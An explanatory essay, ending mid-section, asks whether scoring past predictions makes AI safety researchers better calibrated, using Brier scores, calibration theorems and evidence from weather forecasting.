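# Whether keeping score of past predictions makes AI safety researchers better calibrated

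## Calibration, scores and the kinds of feedback

A person is well calibrated if the things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Anyone can check their calibration by writing down probabilities beforehand and later counting how often the things they gave each probability happened. Weather forecasters, the standard example of good calibration, can do this every day.

AI safety researchers, who try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, constantly make predictions. Many of them work on alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue what its designers intend. They might predict that a training method will still work in a larger model, that a monitor will catch a model misbehaving, or that systems of a certain power will arrive by a certain year. Decisions about what to study and what to release rest partly on these judgements. But much of what alignment researchers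 predict is settled late, ambiguously or never. It therefore isn't obvious that keeping a written record of predictions and scoring them, a method suited to forecasting tomorrow's rain, would make these researchers' probabilities more trustworthy.

The question is hard to answer, partly because "trustworthy" can mean two different virtues and "keeping a record" can mean at least four different practices.

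### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a doctor gives a 50% chance before every birth that the baby will be a boy. About half of babies are boys, so the doctor is almost perfectly calibrated, but parents learn nothing from the predictions. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, use this case to separate calibration from discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not, and which this doctor lacks. Now suppose another doctor always announces "certainly a boy" or "certainly a girl", and is right more often than chance but far less often than certainty implies. That doctor discriminates but is overconfident, which means expressing more certainty than one's accuracy warrants. Underconfidence means expressing less certainty than one's accuracy warrants.

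*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives an example in which it rains on every odd day and never on even days. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, and another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella. A third forecaster says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days. This forecaster is badly calibrated, because it always rains on the 75% days and never on the 25% days. But the forecasts still separate wet days from dry ones, so anyone who noticed the pattern could use them to predict rain perfectly.

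Calibration is therefore a poor test of whether someone knows their subject. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibrated forecasts in the long run, whatever the weather does, by following a procedure that uses no knowledge of weather. Similarly, if about a third of an alignment team's experiments work, a researcher who says "33%" before each one will look excellent on a calibration chart but won't help the team choose which experiment to run.

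### The Brier score

A score that captures both virtues comes from the US Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for rain forecasts. In the form now common for yes-or-no questions, one codes the outcome as 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not, takes the gap between that and the stated probability, squares it, and averages over all the predictions. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and always saying 50% earns 0.25. (Brier added up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so the original scale runs to 2 and its numbers are twice as large.)

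A researcher might have twenty resolved predictions, meaning that each outcome is known and someone has judged it against criteria written beforehand. The researcher gave ten of them 90%, and seven came true. The other ten got 60%, and six came true. In the 90% group, each hit adds 0.01 and each miss adds 0.81, for a total of 2.5. In the 60% group, each hit adds 0.16 and each miss adds 0.36, for a total of 2.4. Dividing the combined 4.9 by twenty gives a Brier score of 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 the researcher would get by saying 50% every time.

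Why so bad? The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. For this researcher:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

0.245 = 0.02 − 0.0025 + 0.2275

Reliability measures miscalibration, so despite the name, a high value is bad. It is the average squared gap between each probability the researcher used and the share of those predictions that came true, weighted by how often the researcher used that probability. The 60% predictions add nothing, since six in ten came true. All of the miscalibration comes from overconfidence in the 90% predictions, of which only 70% came true. Squaring that 20-point gap gives 0.04, and since these predictions are half the record, they add 0.02.

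"Resolution" is the formula's name for discrimination. It compares the share of predictions that came true in each group with the overall share, which was 13 in 20, or 65%. The group shares were 70% and 60%, each 5 points from the average, so the term is 0.05 squared, or 0.0025. This is arguably the more worrying number, because a listener would hear a large difference between "60%" and "90%" when the predictions in the two groups came true at nearly the same rate.

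Uncertainty depends only on how often the predicted things happened, which here gives 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. It is largest when outcomes split evenly and zero when everything turns out the same way. A forecaster can't reduce it by forecasting well, only by picking easier questions. Someone who predicts events that happen 5% of the time, and says 5% every time, scores 0.0475 with no discrimination. That looks five times better than 0.245. Training slides from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, therefore warn against comparing Brier scores across different samples. The warning also applies to researchers who each choose their own questions.

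In Siegert's derivation, reliability and resolution are each a difference between two Brier scores, and uncertainty is the Brier score of someone who states the overall average every time. Changing every 90% to 70% and leaving the 60s alone lowers the score from 0.245 to 0.225, and that improvement of 0.02 is the reliability term. Replacing all twenty predictions with 65% gives a score of 0.2275, so this researcher did worse than a person repeating the average. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody knew the 65% in advance, and ten predictions per group are too few to settle much. Still, it shows that the problem was overconfidence, which raised the score by eight times as much as distinguishing between predictions lowered it.

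### Scoring rules and honesty

A score can do harm if people learn to game it. Brier worried about this at the outset, because forecasters under the older verification schemes could work out which forecast would score well and issue that instead of what they believed.

A proper scoring rule removes the temptation. On such a rule, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define it, a forecaster expects to do best by stating their true belief; the rule is strictly proper if every other answer has a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper. If someone's true belief is p and they report q, their expected score is

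p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

and the only part they control is the last, which is smallest when q equals p. A person who believes 70% and reports 70% expects a score of 0.21. Reporting 90% to look decisive raises that to 0.25.

Squaring the distance between forecast and outcome matters because feedback based on the plain distance would train a lab's staff to exaggerate. Under that rule, someone who believes an event is 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70%, but only 0.30 for saying 100%.

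The logarithmic score is another strictly proper rule, but its penalty has no upper limit, so a single confident miss can outweigh the rest of a record. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, speculates that losses of that size could scare learners away from high probabilities even when those are justified. Strictly proper rules also remove only the incentives to misreport that come from the score itself. A researcher who wants a grant, or wants colleagues to take a risk seriously, may still have reasons to say 90% while believing the probability is lower.

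### Three kinds of feedback

Forecasters can receive different kinds of feedback once outcomes are known. Outcome feedback is information about what happened in each case, such as the method failing on the larger model. Performance feedback is a summary of the forecaster's calibration or bias over many predictions, for example that 70% of the things they called 90% likely came true. Environmental feedback is information about how the cues in a task relate to its outcomes. Stone and Opel give the example of telling a doctor that high fever goes with pneumonia. An alignment researcher might learn which features of a small experiment tend to predict success at scale.

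Building on a distinction in Benson and Önkal (1992), Stone and Opel tested two kinds of feedback in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*. Students judged which of two periods the art on a slide came from. Those who saw a graph of their own calibration became less overconfident but no better at telling the periods apart. Those who got a lecture on art history became better at telling them apart, and also became more overconfident on the easier slides. One experiment with undergraduates doesn't settle how experts learn, but it gives a reason not to expect one kind of feedback to have the same effect as another.

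A researcher who records predictions and their results gets only outcome feedback, even after years of diligent logging. Performance feedback also requires someone to tally the results, and environmental feedback requires someone to work out why the wrong predictions were wrong.

### Four things a record might do

If the predictions a researcher makes with 90% confidence come true 70% of the time, a record of those predictions could help the researcher or other people in several quite different ways.

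Researchers might learn from the record of their past predictions. A researcher who sees that they have been overconfident might start saying 70% in cases where they used to say 90%. People who recommend keeping score usually have this change in the researcher's own judgment in mind.

Keeping score might instead work through accountability. A researcher who knows that colleagues will see the result may think longer before writing 90%, look for reasons the prediction could fail, or check how similar experiments went. None of this requires learning from past outcomes, so the effect could begin before any prediction has resolved. It could also disappear once colleagues stop looking at the results.

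A record can also help the people who use a researcher's forecasts, even if the researcher's own calibration doesn't improve. A manager who has seen that the researcher's 90% predictions come true about 70% of the time can plan for 70%. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) points out that a decision-maker can rely on calibration without knowing what information the forecaster has. It also notes the familiar problem that a forecaster who always reports the overall frequency may be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing what to do. A manager therefore also needs the record to show discrimination, which is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't.

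The last possibility is recalibration, which means correcting stated probabilities with a formula fitted to the forecaster's past record. Brier's paper contains an example where this would have helped. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, it rained 7% of the time when the forecast was below 20%, and the share rose steadily with the forecast, but it reached only 50% when the forecast was 80% or higher. The forecasts separated wet periods from dry ones, but the highest probabilities were too high. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale, though a spreadsheet could have made the adjustment instead. Foster and Hart prove that a very simple version, which replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on the previous days that got the same forecast, works even as the forecasts come in. Over a long enough run, this lowers the Brier score by the amount of the miscalibration,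 however erratic the weather.

A formula of this kind can't add knowledge. According to the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert, statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability, but it cannot improve resolution. For the researcher with twenty predictions, the best available correction changes 90% to 70% and leaves two groups of predictions that are still almost indistinguishable.

A lab could still gain a good deal from recalibrating its researchers' forecasts even if the researchers learn little from their records. But if the benefit comes mostly from accountability, a private log, which many individuals would choose, may be nearly useless.

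### What alignment researchers predict, and when they find out

How much of this feedback researchers can get depends on how soon they learn the answers, which varies widely among the different kinds of alignment research.

Predictions about experiment results are among the quickest to resolve, usually within days or weeks. A researcher might predict whether a technique for detecting deceptive answers will still work on a model it was not built for, or whether a model trained to refuse harmful requests will comply when they are prompted in a new style. The researcher can write down in advance what will count as success. Someone who runs experiments regularly could collect dozens of resolved predictions in a year.

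Predictions about benchmark scores and model behaviour take months to resolve. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, so a prediction like "the best model will pass 80% of this one by June" is easy to judge. It is much harder to judge a prediction that the next generation of models will deceive their users more often, because people must first agree on what counts as deception and who measures it.

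Other predictions concern catastrophic risk, the risk that advanced AI will cause a disaster on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. These predictions take decades to resolve, or never do. A person who gives a 10% chance to such a disaster by 2060 is not refuted if none has happened by then, and if one does happen, there may be nobody left to score the prediction.

Delayed scores may also slow learning. Greenberg's paper describes a training app that offers thousands of questions and scores each answer immediately, based on the theory, which Greenberg calls speculation, that people learn fastest when they see the result right after making a judgement. Alignment researchers can practise on such an app, but their own subject won't provide so many questions with immediate scores.

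In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) worked out when a coherent forecaster, one whose probabilities obey the rules of probability theory, should expect to be calibrated. A forecaster who knows how all the earlier predictions turned out before making each new one should always expect to be. Without that knowledge, a forecaster who regards a set of events as interchangeable should expect to be calibrated only if they also regard the events as independent. Twenty forecasts about AI in 2045, all written this year, meet neither condition. No outcomes will arrive between forecasts, and most of the twenty probably depend on the same few assumptions about how fast AI improves, so they will tend to be right or wrong together. Even someone who reasoned flawlessly should not expect the 80% predictions in that batch to come true 80% of the time.

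A record of past predictions can give a researcher frequent feedback on forecasts about experiments, some on forecasts about models, and almost none on forecasts about catastrophe, where the probabilities matter most. The hope that keeping score will improve those long-range forecasts therefore depends on habits from short-range forecasting carrying over.

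## What a record of outcomes can and cannot reveal

Even researchers who learn within weeks whether their predictions came true need many results before they can rule out luck. A perfectly calibrated person who made ten predictions with 90% confidence would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time, so the researcher who got seven right may not be overconfident.

### How many predictions it takes

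Suppose the things a researcher calls 90% likely really happen 80% of the time. How many of those predictions must resolve before a colleague can tell this researcher from a calibrated one? That depends on how often the colleague is willing to be wrong. A common convention allows a 5% chance of finding fault with a calibrated forecaster, in either direction, and asks for an 80% chance of catching the overconfident one. These choices give the multipliers 1.96 and 0.84 in the usual formula, which approximates the spread of luck with a bell curve:

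n = [(1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]²

n = [(0.588 + 0.336) / 0.1]² ≈ 86

Out of 86 predictions made at 90% confidence, the calibrated forecaster should get about 77 right and the overconfident one about 69. Luck typically moves those totals by three or four, so the gap is just wide enough to see. A researcher who makes ten such predictions a year would need more than eight years to collect 86, and the calculation assumes that their habits don't change in that time. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a similar figure using a different method, with on the order of a hundred forecasts needed at each probability to get the error down to 10 points.

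Large calibration errors show up much sooner than small ones. If only 70% of the predictions made with 90% confidence come true, about 24 predictions are enough to reveal the error, but if 85% come true, it takes about 316, or more than thirty years.

Pooling predictions across confidence levels makes consistent overconfidence easier to detect. A researcher who is ten points overconfident at each of five levels, from 55% to 95%, and makes ten predictions a year at each, could detect this from about 140 predictions, which takes just under three years. But pooling hides faults that cancel out, such as overconfidence at 90% and underconfidence at 60%. Testing each level separately makes false alarms more likely. With ten levels and a 5% chance of a false alarm at each, the chance of at least one is about 40%.

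Some of this noise is unavoidable, however good the forecaster. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) notes that independent fair coin flips are enough to produce a total calibration error that grows with the square root of the number of forecasts. If someone correctly gives heads a 50% chance before each flip, the share of heads will still differ from 50% by an average of about nine percentage points after twenty flips and about four after a hundred.

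### Predictions that fail together

All of these numbers hold only if the predictions are independent. Forecasts about AI in 2045 aren't, and neither are many short-range ones. For example, whether a model passes a coding test by December and whether it passes a hacking test by then both depend partly on how much computing power the labs bought.

Statisticians can express the damage as an effective sample size, meaning the number of independent predictions that would carry as much information. If each pair of outcomes among twenty predictions has a correlation of 0.3 (an illustrative figure), then

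effective number = 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) = 20 / 6.7 ≈ 3

Adding more predictions of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3. Waiting for new years with new surprises does help. But if each year's batch of twenty counts as three independent predictions, and the years are independent of one another, collecting the equivalent of 86 predictions takes about 29 years.

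One surprising year can make a whole field look miscalibrated. Suppose, as an extreme case, that everyone in a field gives 90% to each of twenty statements such as "no model will pass this test by December", and that all twenty depend on whether a single breakthrough happens, which has a 10% chance each year. These forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but in nine years out of ten all twenty statements come true and they look underconfident. In the tenth year all twenty fail and they look badly overconfident. Their record looks wrong every year, and asking more people doesn't help, because a hundred forecasters who answer the same twenty questions are still scored against only twenty outcomes.

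Forecasters in other fields have this problem too. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (Graziani, Rosner and colleagues, 2019) points out that a forecasting system's successive results are often strongly correlated, but that earlier recalibration methods treated them as independent.

Predictions can also be dependent simply because the same person made them all. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) describes an argument by J. M. Harrison about someone who estimates unrelated quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury. If 80% of the true values are above the person's median estimates, the person evidently tends to guess low, and that tendency links their estimates of otherwise unrelated quantities. Harrison concluded that someone unsure of their own calibration should never regard two of their predictions as independent.

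### Rare events

A record of outcomes is least informative about small probabilities. Suppose one researcher gives each of a hundred independent disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. The chance that none of the hundred happens is 37% if the first researcher is right and 90% if the second is. So a hundred predictions without a disaster would favour the lower figure by only about 2.5 to 1. Rejecting the 1% figure at the 5% level would take 299 independent predictions without a disaster.

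The Brier score does not solve this problem. If the true probability is 1%, a researcher who says 0.1% will score worse than one who says 1% by an average of only 0.000081 per question, which is too small to distinguish from chance in any record a person could keep. Yet the two forecasts differ by a factor of ten, which could easily determine whether a precaution is worth taking.

Labs can sometimes test a probability by repetition. To check a claim that a model gives a dangerous answer to 1% of a certain kind of request, testers can send thousands of these requests and count the dangerous answers. But a forecast that AI will cause a catastrophe in the next decade gets at most one outcome, because nobody can rerun the decade. No feasible record of forecasts like this will show whether the right probability was 1% or 0.1%, so people have to judge them by the reasoning behind them.

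### What a perfect reasoner would expect

Theory might supply the reassurance that such noisy records do not. Coherent forecasters should expect to be calibrated if they learn each outcome before making the next forecast. Dawid proved a strong form of this rule, showing that a coherent Bayesian who gets this feedback and updates by the rules of probability as evidence arrives must be certain of being calibrated in the long run.

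The proof works for any selection of days, such as those with a forecast near 30% or those that followed rain, as long as the rule for choosing them uses only what the forecaster knew beforehand. On each chosen day, the forecaster's expected error (the outcome minus the forecast) is zero, given everything that has happened so far. Such errors average out over time, so the forecaster must believe that the average forecast and the share of rainy days will converge as the number of chosen days grows without limit.

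The theorem guarantees calibration only in the forecaster's own opinion. In a published comment on the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane pointed out that a person who is certain it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered one is coherent and expects to be calibrated, but will be wrong within days. Kadane added that the theorem requires a perfect memory and a prior opinion about every discovery that might ever matter, and that no finite run of results can settle what happens in the limit.

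Dawid thought the theorem counted against the theory of coherence. A coherent forecaster has to give zero probability to being miscalibrated in the long run, however bad their record looks. Suppose a researcher sees that their 90% predictions have come true 70% of the time and decides to say 70% whenever they would have said 90%. If they already knew all those results when they arrived at 90%, they are now giving the same event two probabilities on the same evidence, which is incoherent. Dawid advised making the change anyway. He thought people should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as they would treat a statistical program, and change them when they conflict with reality, but he could not guarantee that this would improve anyone's forecasts.

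So the theorem gives little support to keeping score. An ideal reasoner would already have learned from every past miss and would have no use for a calibration chart. Real people might have a use for one, but experiments would have to show whether it changes their forecasts. Kadane and Lichtenstein, who reviewed theorems of this kind in the same year, suggested that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced.

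### Calibration without knowledge

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, prove that a forecaster can be calibrated without any knowledge of the weather. They treat forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature, who can choose the weather to make the forecasts miscalibrated. Nature can defeat a forecaster who follows a fixed rule by working out each forecast in advance and making it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. But a forecaster who chooses partly at random can be calibrated whatever weather Nature chooses.

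*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a very simple procedure for making calibrated forecasts of rain. For each probability they use, the forecaster keeps a running total of how many more rainy days there have been than implied on the days given that forecast. If any probability's total is exactly zero, the forecaster announces that probability. Otherwise, there must be two neighbouring probabilities where the lower has had too much rain and the upper too little, because the 0% days can't have had too little rain and the 100% days can't have had too much. The forecaster then picks between those two at random.

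If it has rained three more times than forecast on the 60% days and one time fewer than forecast on the 70% days, the forecaster chooses the next forecast at random, saying 60% with probability one quarter and 70% with probability three quarters. Rain would make the 60% record worse and the 70% record better, and a dry day would do the reverse. With those odds, the expected gains and losses nearly cancel whether or not it rains, so the record as a whole improves over time. Foster and Hart call this "backcasting" because the forecaster is correcting the past record rather than predicting the weather.

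A researcher could do something similar without any mathematics. If only seven of their ten 90% predictions came true, they could add twenty predictions that are practically certain, label them all 90%, and end up with 27 out of 30, which is exactly 90%. The chart would look perfect, but the researcher would know no more than before about which experiments work.

An ignorant forecaster can still pass stricter tests of calibration, such as those that check forecasts separately on odd and even days, or on days after rain. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) describe a result by the economist Alvaro Sandroni about tests that end after a fixed number of forecasts and reliably pass anyone who knows the true probabilities. For any such test, an ignorant forecaster who knows the rules has a randomised strategy that will probably pass. However, this result applies only to pass-or-fail tests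 of a single forecaster. If two researchers answer the same questions, a colleague can still compare their Brier scores, which reward discrimination as well as calibration.

Calibration is still useful to people who act on forecasts. In Foster and Hart's example, a traveller in a strange city can follow a personal rule such as "take an umbrella if the chance of rain is above 70%" if the local forecasts are calibrated. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows more generally that, over a long enough run, someone who acts on calibrated forecasts as if they were true probabilities could not have done better by consistently reading each forecast as some other number. This holds for any goals, as long as the stakes are limited.

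By Hart's calculation, 1,000 forecasts are enough for the guarantee to bring the expected calibration error down to 10 points, whatever the outcomes, and 8,000 are enough for 5 points. A researcher who resolves a hundred predictions a year would need ten years to reach the first target and eighty to reach the second. In the original guarantee, the total error grows no faster than the number of forecasts raised to the power of 2/3. Mathematicians have improved on this only slightly. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) lowered the exponent to about 0.663. Like Dawid's theorem, these results require each outcome to be known before the next forecast.

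### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Unlike rain, people respond to forecasts. In *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, Foster and Hart (2018) study what happens when someone sees the forecast and then decides whether the event will occur. The forecaster then can't guarantee ordinary calibration, even by randomising, because that person can always do the opposite of what the forecast suggests.

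When an AI lab acts on a warning, it can prevent the outcome that was forecast. Suppose an alignment researcher gives an 80% chance that users will trick a new model into helping with cyberattacks. The lab adds a filter in response, and no attack happens. The log now records a miss with a Brier score of 0.64, although the warning may have been both correct and useful.

When people's response varies smoothly with a forecast, some forecast will still be accurate after they respond to it. Suppose the chance of an attack is 80% if nobody gives a warning, and each percentage point in the forecast prompts enough work to lower that chance by half a point. A forecast of 80% lowers the chance to 40% and so looks far too pessimistic, while a forecast of 53% lowers it to 53% and is calibrated. A researcher who cared only about calibration would therefore say 53%, which would leave an attack more likely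 than if they had said 80%. Scoring such forecasts like weather forecasts, which don't affect the weather, could penalize researchers for giving effective warnings.

### How experience can raise confidence without accuracy

Actions also affect which outcomes people see. In a 1978 article in *Psychological Review*, the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth asked why people have such confidence in judgements that research had shown to be poor. They noted that people usually make judgements to choose what to do. An employer who hires one applicant and rejects another sees how the first performs but never learns how the second would have performed. Hiring can also improve the chosen applicant's performance, because the job comes with training.

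Suppose a team leader has a hundred proposals for detecting deceptive models, sixty of which would work, and funds twenty without being able to tell which are good. About twelve of the twenty would have worked anyway, and the extra staff and attention make four more succeed. The leader sees sixteen successes out of twenty and concludes that they are good at picking research. About 48 of the eighty rejected proposals would also have worked, but nobody tried them. Decisions about releasing models have the same problem, since a lab that holds back a model it considers dangerous doesn't find out what would have happened if it had released it.

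In Einhorn and Hogarth's model, confidence depends on how much experience people have and how often they get positive and negative feedback. People also find it hard to look for evidence that would prove them wrong. Twenty years of one-sided results could therefore make the team leader very confident without improving their accuracy. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* also describes a 1965 experiment by Stuart Oskamp in which the gap between people's confidence and their accuracy grew as they read successive parts of a case study.

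Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know what happened to believe that they had expected it. In the 1970s the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people for the chances of various events during President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their answers. When people believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. A researcher who relies on memory will therefore find few surprises to learn from. The simplest reason to write predictions down beforehand, with a date and a number, is that a researcher who wrote 40% in March can't honestly claim in June to have been nearly sure.

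## Weather forecasters and intelligence analysts: two professions with long records

American weather forecasters have published rain probabilities since 1955, when the Travelers Weather Service began issuing them in Hartford, Connecticut. The government's National Weather Service began issuing them nationwide in 1965 (Winkler and Murphy, 1975, *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*). A 30% forecast means a 30% chance that at least 0.01 inches of rain or snow will fall at an average point in the area during a set period, and an official rain gauge soon shows whether it did. If making predictions and seeing what happened is enough to make people calibrated, these forecasters should be calibrated.

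Early evidence suggested that weather forecasters were well calibrated. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) looked at everyday forecasts and experiments in the United States and concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and for daily high and low temperatures. A forecaster might, for example, give a 75% chance that tomorrow's high will fall between 60°F and 66°F. In St. Louis, 14 forecasters made 771 sets of rain forecasts in the winter of 1972–73, and Winkler and Murphy found their probabilities for an average point in the area "quite reliable".

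### What the large checks found

Later checks covered far more forecasts and found worse calibration. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared 169,163 forecasts from the company's website with rain records at 42 US locations over 14 months. Most same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% roughly matched how often it rained, but the lower ones did not. The most common same-day forecast was a 20% chance of rain, and it rained only 5.5% of the time after those forecasts.

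The table shows how these forecasts did at different lead times. The skill score is the percentage by which a set of forecasts lowers the Brier score compared with always forecasting the average frequency of rain. A perfect forecaster gets 100%, and a negative score means repeating the average would have been better.

| Days ahead | Average forecast | How often it rained | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
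| 0 | 23.2% | 18.0% | 35.9% |
| 1 | 24.5% | 21.2% | 32.4% |
| 3 | 24.2% | 21.1% | 16.1% |
| 5 | 23.1% | 21.0% | 8.1% |
| 7 | 19.8% | 21.2% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 26.5% | 21.3% | −12.0% |
| 9 | 23.0% | 20.9% | −8.2% |

Forecasts inevitably become less skillful as they look further ahead, because the weather gets harder to predict, but they can stay calibrated. Bickel and Kim point out that a 60% forecast should come true 60% of the time whether it concerns the next hour or the next year. But The Weather Channel's nine-day forecasts gave chances of rain from 0% to 60%, while the actual frequency of rain after those forecasts ranged only from 12% to 32%.

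*Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) checked almost 13 million forecasts of the chance of rain from The Weather Channel, the National Weather Service and CustomWeather. The forecasts covered 734 weather stations and were made between November 2008 and October 2010. The National Weather Service did better than The Weather Channel, and its skill scores from October to March were 47% one day ahead and 33% three days ahead. But it underestimated the chance of rain. In the warmer half of the year, its forecasts three days ahead gave an average chance of 15.8%, and it rained 21.9% of the time.

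In those warmer months, only two of the National Weather Service's day-ahead probabilities, 10% and 90%, passed a strict statistical test of calibration. With roughly 250,000 day-ahead forecasts, though, such a test can detect errors too small to matter to most users. The forecasts of 20% and 30% came very close, and adding about five points to those between 40% and 80% would have improved them. The Weather Channel had larger errors. When it forecast a 70% chance of rain for the next day, rain fell 84% of the time, more often than when it forecast 80%.

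Weather forecasters are well calibrated by the standards of most professions, but not uniformly. Their forecasts also separated wet days from dry ones much better than the calibration errors might suggest. Bickel and colleagues found that, at the lead times where the forecasts had any real skill, this discrimination added far more to the skill score than miscalibration subtracted.

### Whether feedback deserves the credit

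Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, list meteorologists, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players as the usual exceptions to widespread miscalibration, and note that all three get timely feedback. The usual contrast is with physicians, who may never learn that a diagnosis was wrong. But these comparisons can't show that feedback causes good calibration, because the groups differ in many other ways.

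A weather forecaster could have had years of outcome feedback, from seeing whether it rained, with little or no performance feedback, such as a calibration chart. Murphy and Winkler's *Probability Forecasts* (1974) reports a 1972 mail survey that asked 689 National Weather Service forecasters whether information about the accuracy and reliability of their forecasts was available to them, and what effect it had. Some performance feedback did exist by then. In 1967 Lawrence Hughes, of the service's Central Region, had written a memorandum on using the region's verification printout to improve rain forecasts.

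*Impacts of feedback and experience on the quality of subjective probability forecasts* (Murphy and Daan, 1984) describes a field experiment, named after the Dutch town of Zierikzee, in which weather forecasters gave probabilities for two years and saw their first-year results before the second year. Their calibration improved. The experiment is about the closest test in the weather literature of what an alignment researcher would do with a prediction log, and the result is encouraging.

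The experiment had no control group, however, so nobody knows how forecasters who did not see their results would have done in the second year. They too would have had a year's practice at giving probabilities, and might have taken more care because they knew someone was scoring them. The weather may also have differed between the two years. Suppose it rains on 20% of the days when a forecaster says 30%. If the next year is wetter and it rains on 30% of such days, those forecasts will look perfectly calibrated even if the forecaster has learned nothing.

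Weather forecasters also have several advantages besides being shown a score. They forecast many similar cases. Five of the St. Louis forecasters each made more than 100 sets of forecasts in a little over four months. Forecasters also know the base rate, meaning how often the event usually happens. It rained in about a fifth of the periods that Bickel and Kim checked, so a forecaster with no other information can start from that figure. An alignment researcher who wonders whether a new training method will make a model deceptive usually has no base rate to start from.

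By the early 1970s, American forecasters also routinely received probabilities that a computer had produced by statistical methods. A forecaster who copied well-fitted probabilities would be calibrated without learning anything from past mistakes. Copying can't fully explain forecasters' calibration, because the computer's probabilities are sometimes bad. The Weather Channel's staff rarely changed the computer's forecasts for more than six days ahead, and those forecasts had no skill. Bickel and Kim concluded that the human forecasters added considerable skill at shorter range, although part of the difference must arise because nearer weather is easier to predict.

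The St. Louis experiment also suggests that calibration depends on the question being familiar and clearly defined. Alongside the official forecast for an average point, which they had years of experience making, the forecasters gave the chance of rain on the same days at one or more of twenty gauges across the area. Their probabilities on this less familiar question were on average considerably too low. Some of them may have confused the two questions. In the 1972 survey, only 40% of forecasters preferred the official definition of a rain probability, while 36% preferred the chance of rain somewhere in the area.

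This gives some reason to doubt that scoring short-range predictions will improve long-range ones. If forecasters who were well calibrated about rain at an average point in a city were not well calibrated about rain somewhere in that city, then AI safety researchers who are well calibrated about next week's experiment may not be well calibrated about how AI systems will behave in 2045.

### House rules and the missing 50%

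An organisation can also know about a calibration error and keep it. The Weather Channel deliberately avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain because it believed viewers would take that to mean it didn't know. Among its eight-day forecasts, Bickel and Kim counted 4,082 forecasts of 60% and only 95 of 50%. But a 50% forecast is informative, because it is more than twice the usual chance of rain.

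Bickel and Kim worked closely with a Weather Channel meteorologist and published their results in December 2008, partly in the hope that the company would improve its forecasts. Nearly all of the forecasts in the second, larger check were made later, and Bickel and colleagues found that the company still avoided forecasting a 50% chance. The company had received high-quality feedback on its performance, but it preferred to keep its policy on how to talk to the public.

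The Weather Channel also overstated the chance of rain in the first check, with average forecasts too high at nine of the ten lead times. In the warmer months its same-day forecasts averaged 26%, though it rained less than 18% of the time. Bickel and Kim suspected the software. Forecasters changed a description, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then adjusted the probabilities to fit. It seemed to treat all probabilities below 30% as nearly equivalent, because they all counted as dry. Incentives are another plausible explanation, since people resent an unexpected soaking more than an unneeded umbrella. In the later check, next-day forecasts overstated the chance of rain by less, and forecasts three to seven days ahead understated it.

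Other sources give better evidence that forecasters respond to their audience. About half of the forecasters in the 1972 survey said their impressions of how the public understood rain probabilities affected their forecasts. Some moved their forecasts towards a plain yes or no, and others towards the average frequency of rain. Joslyn (2007) cites evidence that forecasters overpredict bad weather when safety is at stake. An alignment researcher who warns of a dangerous model has a similar reason to overstate the probability, and a calibration chart wouldn't remove that reason.

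### Seasonal outlooks, where the average moved

Forecasting whole seasons is much closer to what alignment researchers do, because outcomes are few and arrive slowly. Wilks (2000), in *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98*, checked four years of official US outlooks, in which forecasters used their judgement to combine several statistical and computer predictions. For each of 102 areas, the forecasters gave the chance that a coming month or season would be cool, near normal or warm. Each category covered a third of the temperatures from 1961 to 1990. They did the same for dry, near-normal and wet weather.

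The outlooks were strongly biased towards cool and dry conditions. The seasonal forecasts with the shortest lead time gave a warm season an average chance of 35%, but about 49% of seasons were warm. Wilks explains that 1995–98 was warmer and wetter than the 1961–90 period that defined "normal", and that the forecasters evidently had not updated their base rates to allow for this.

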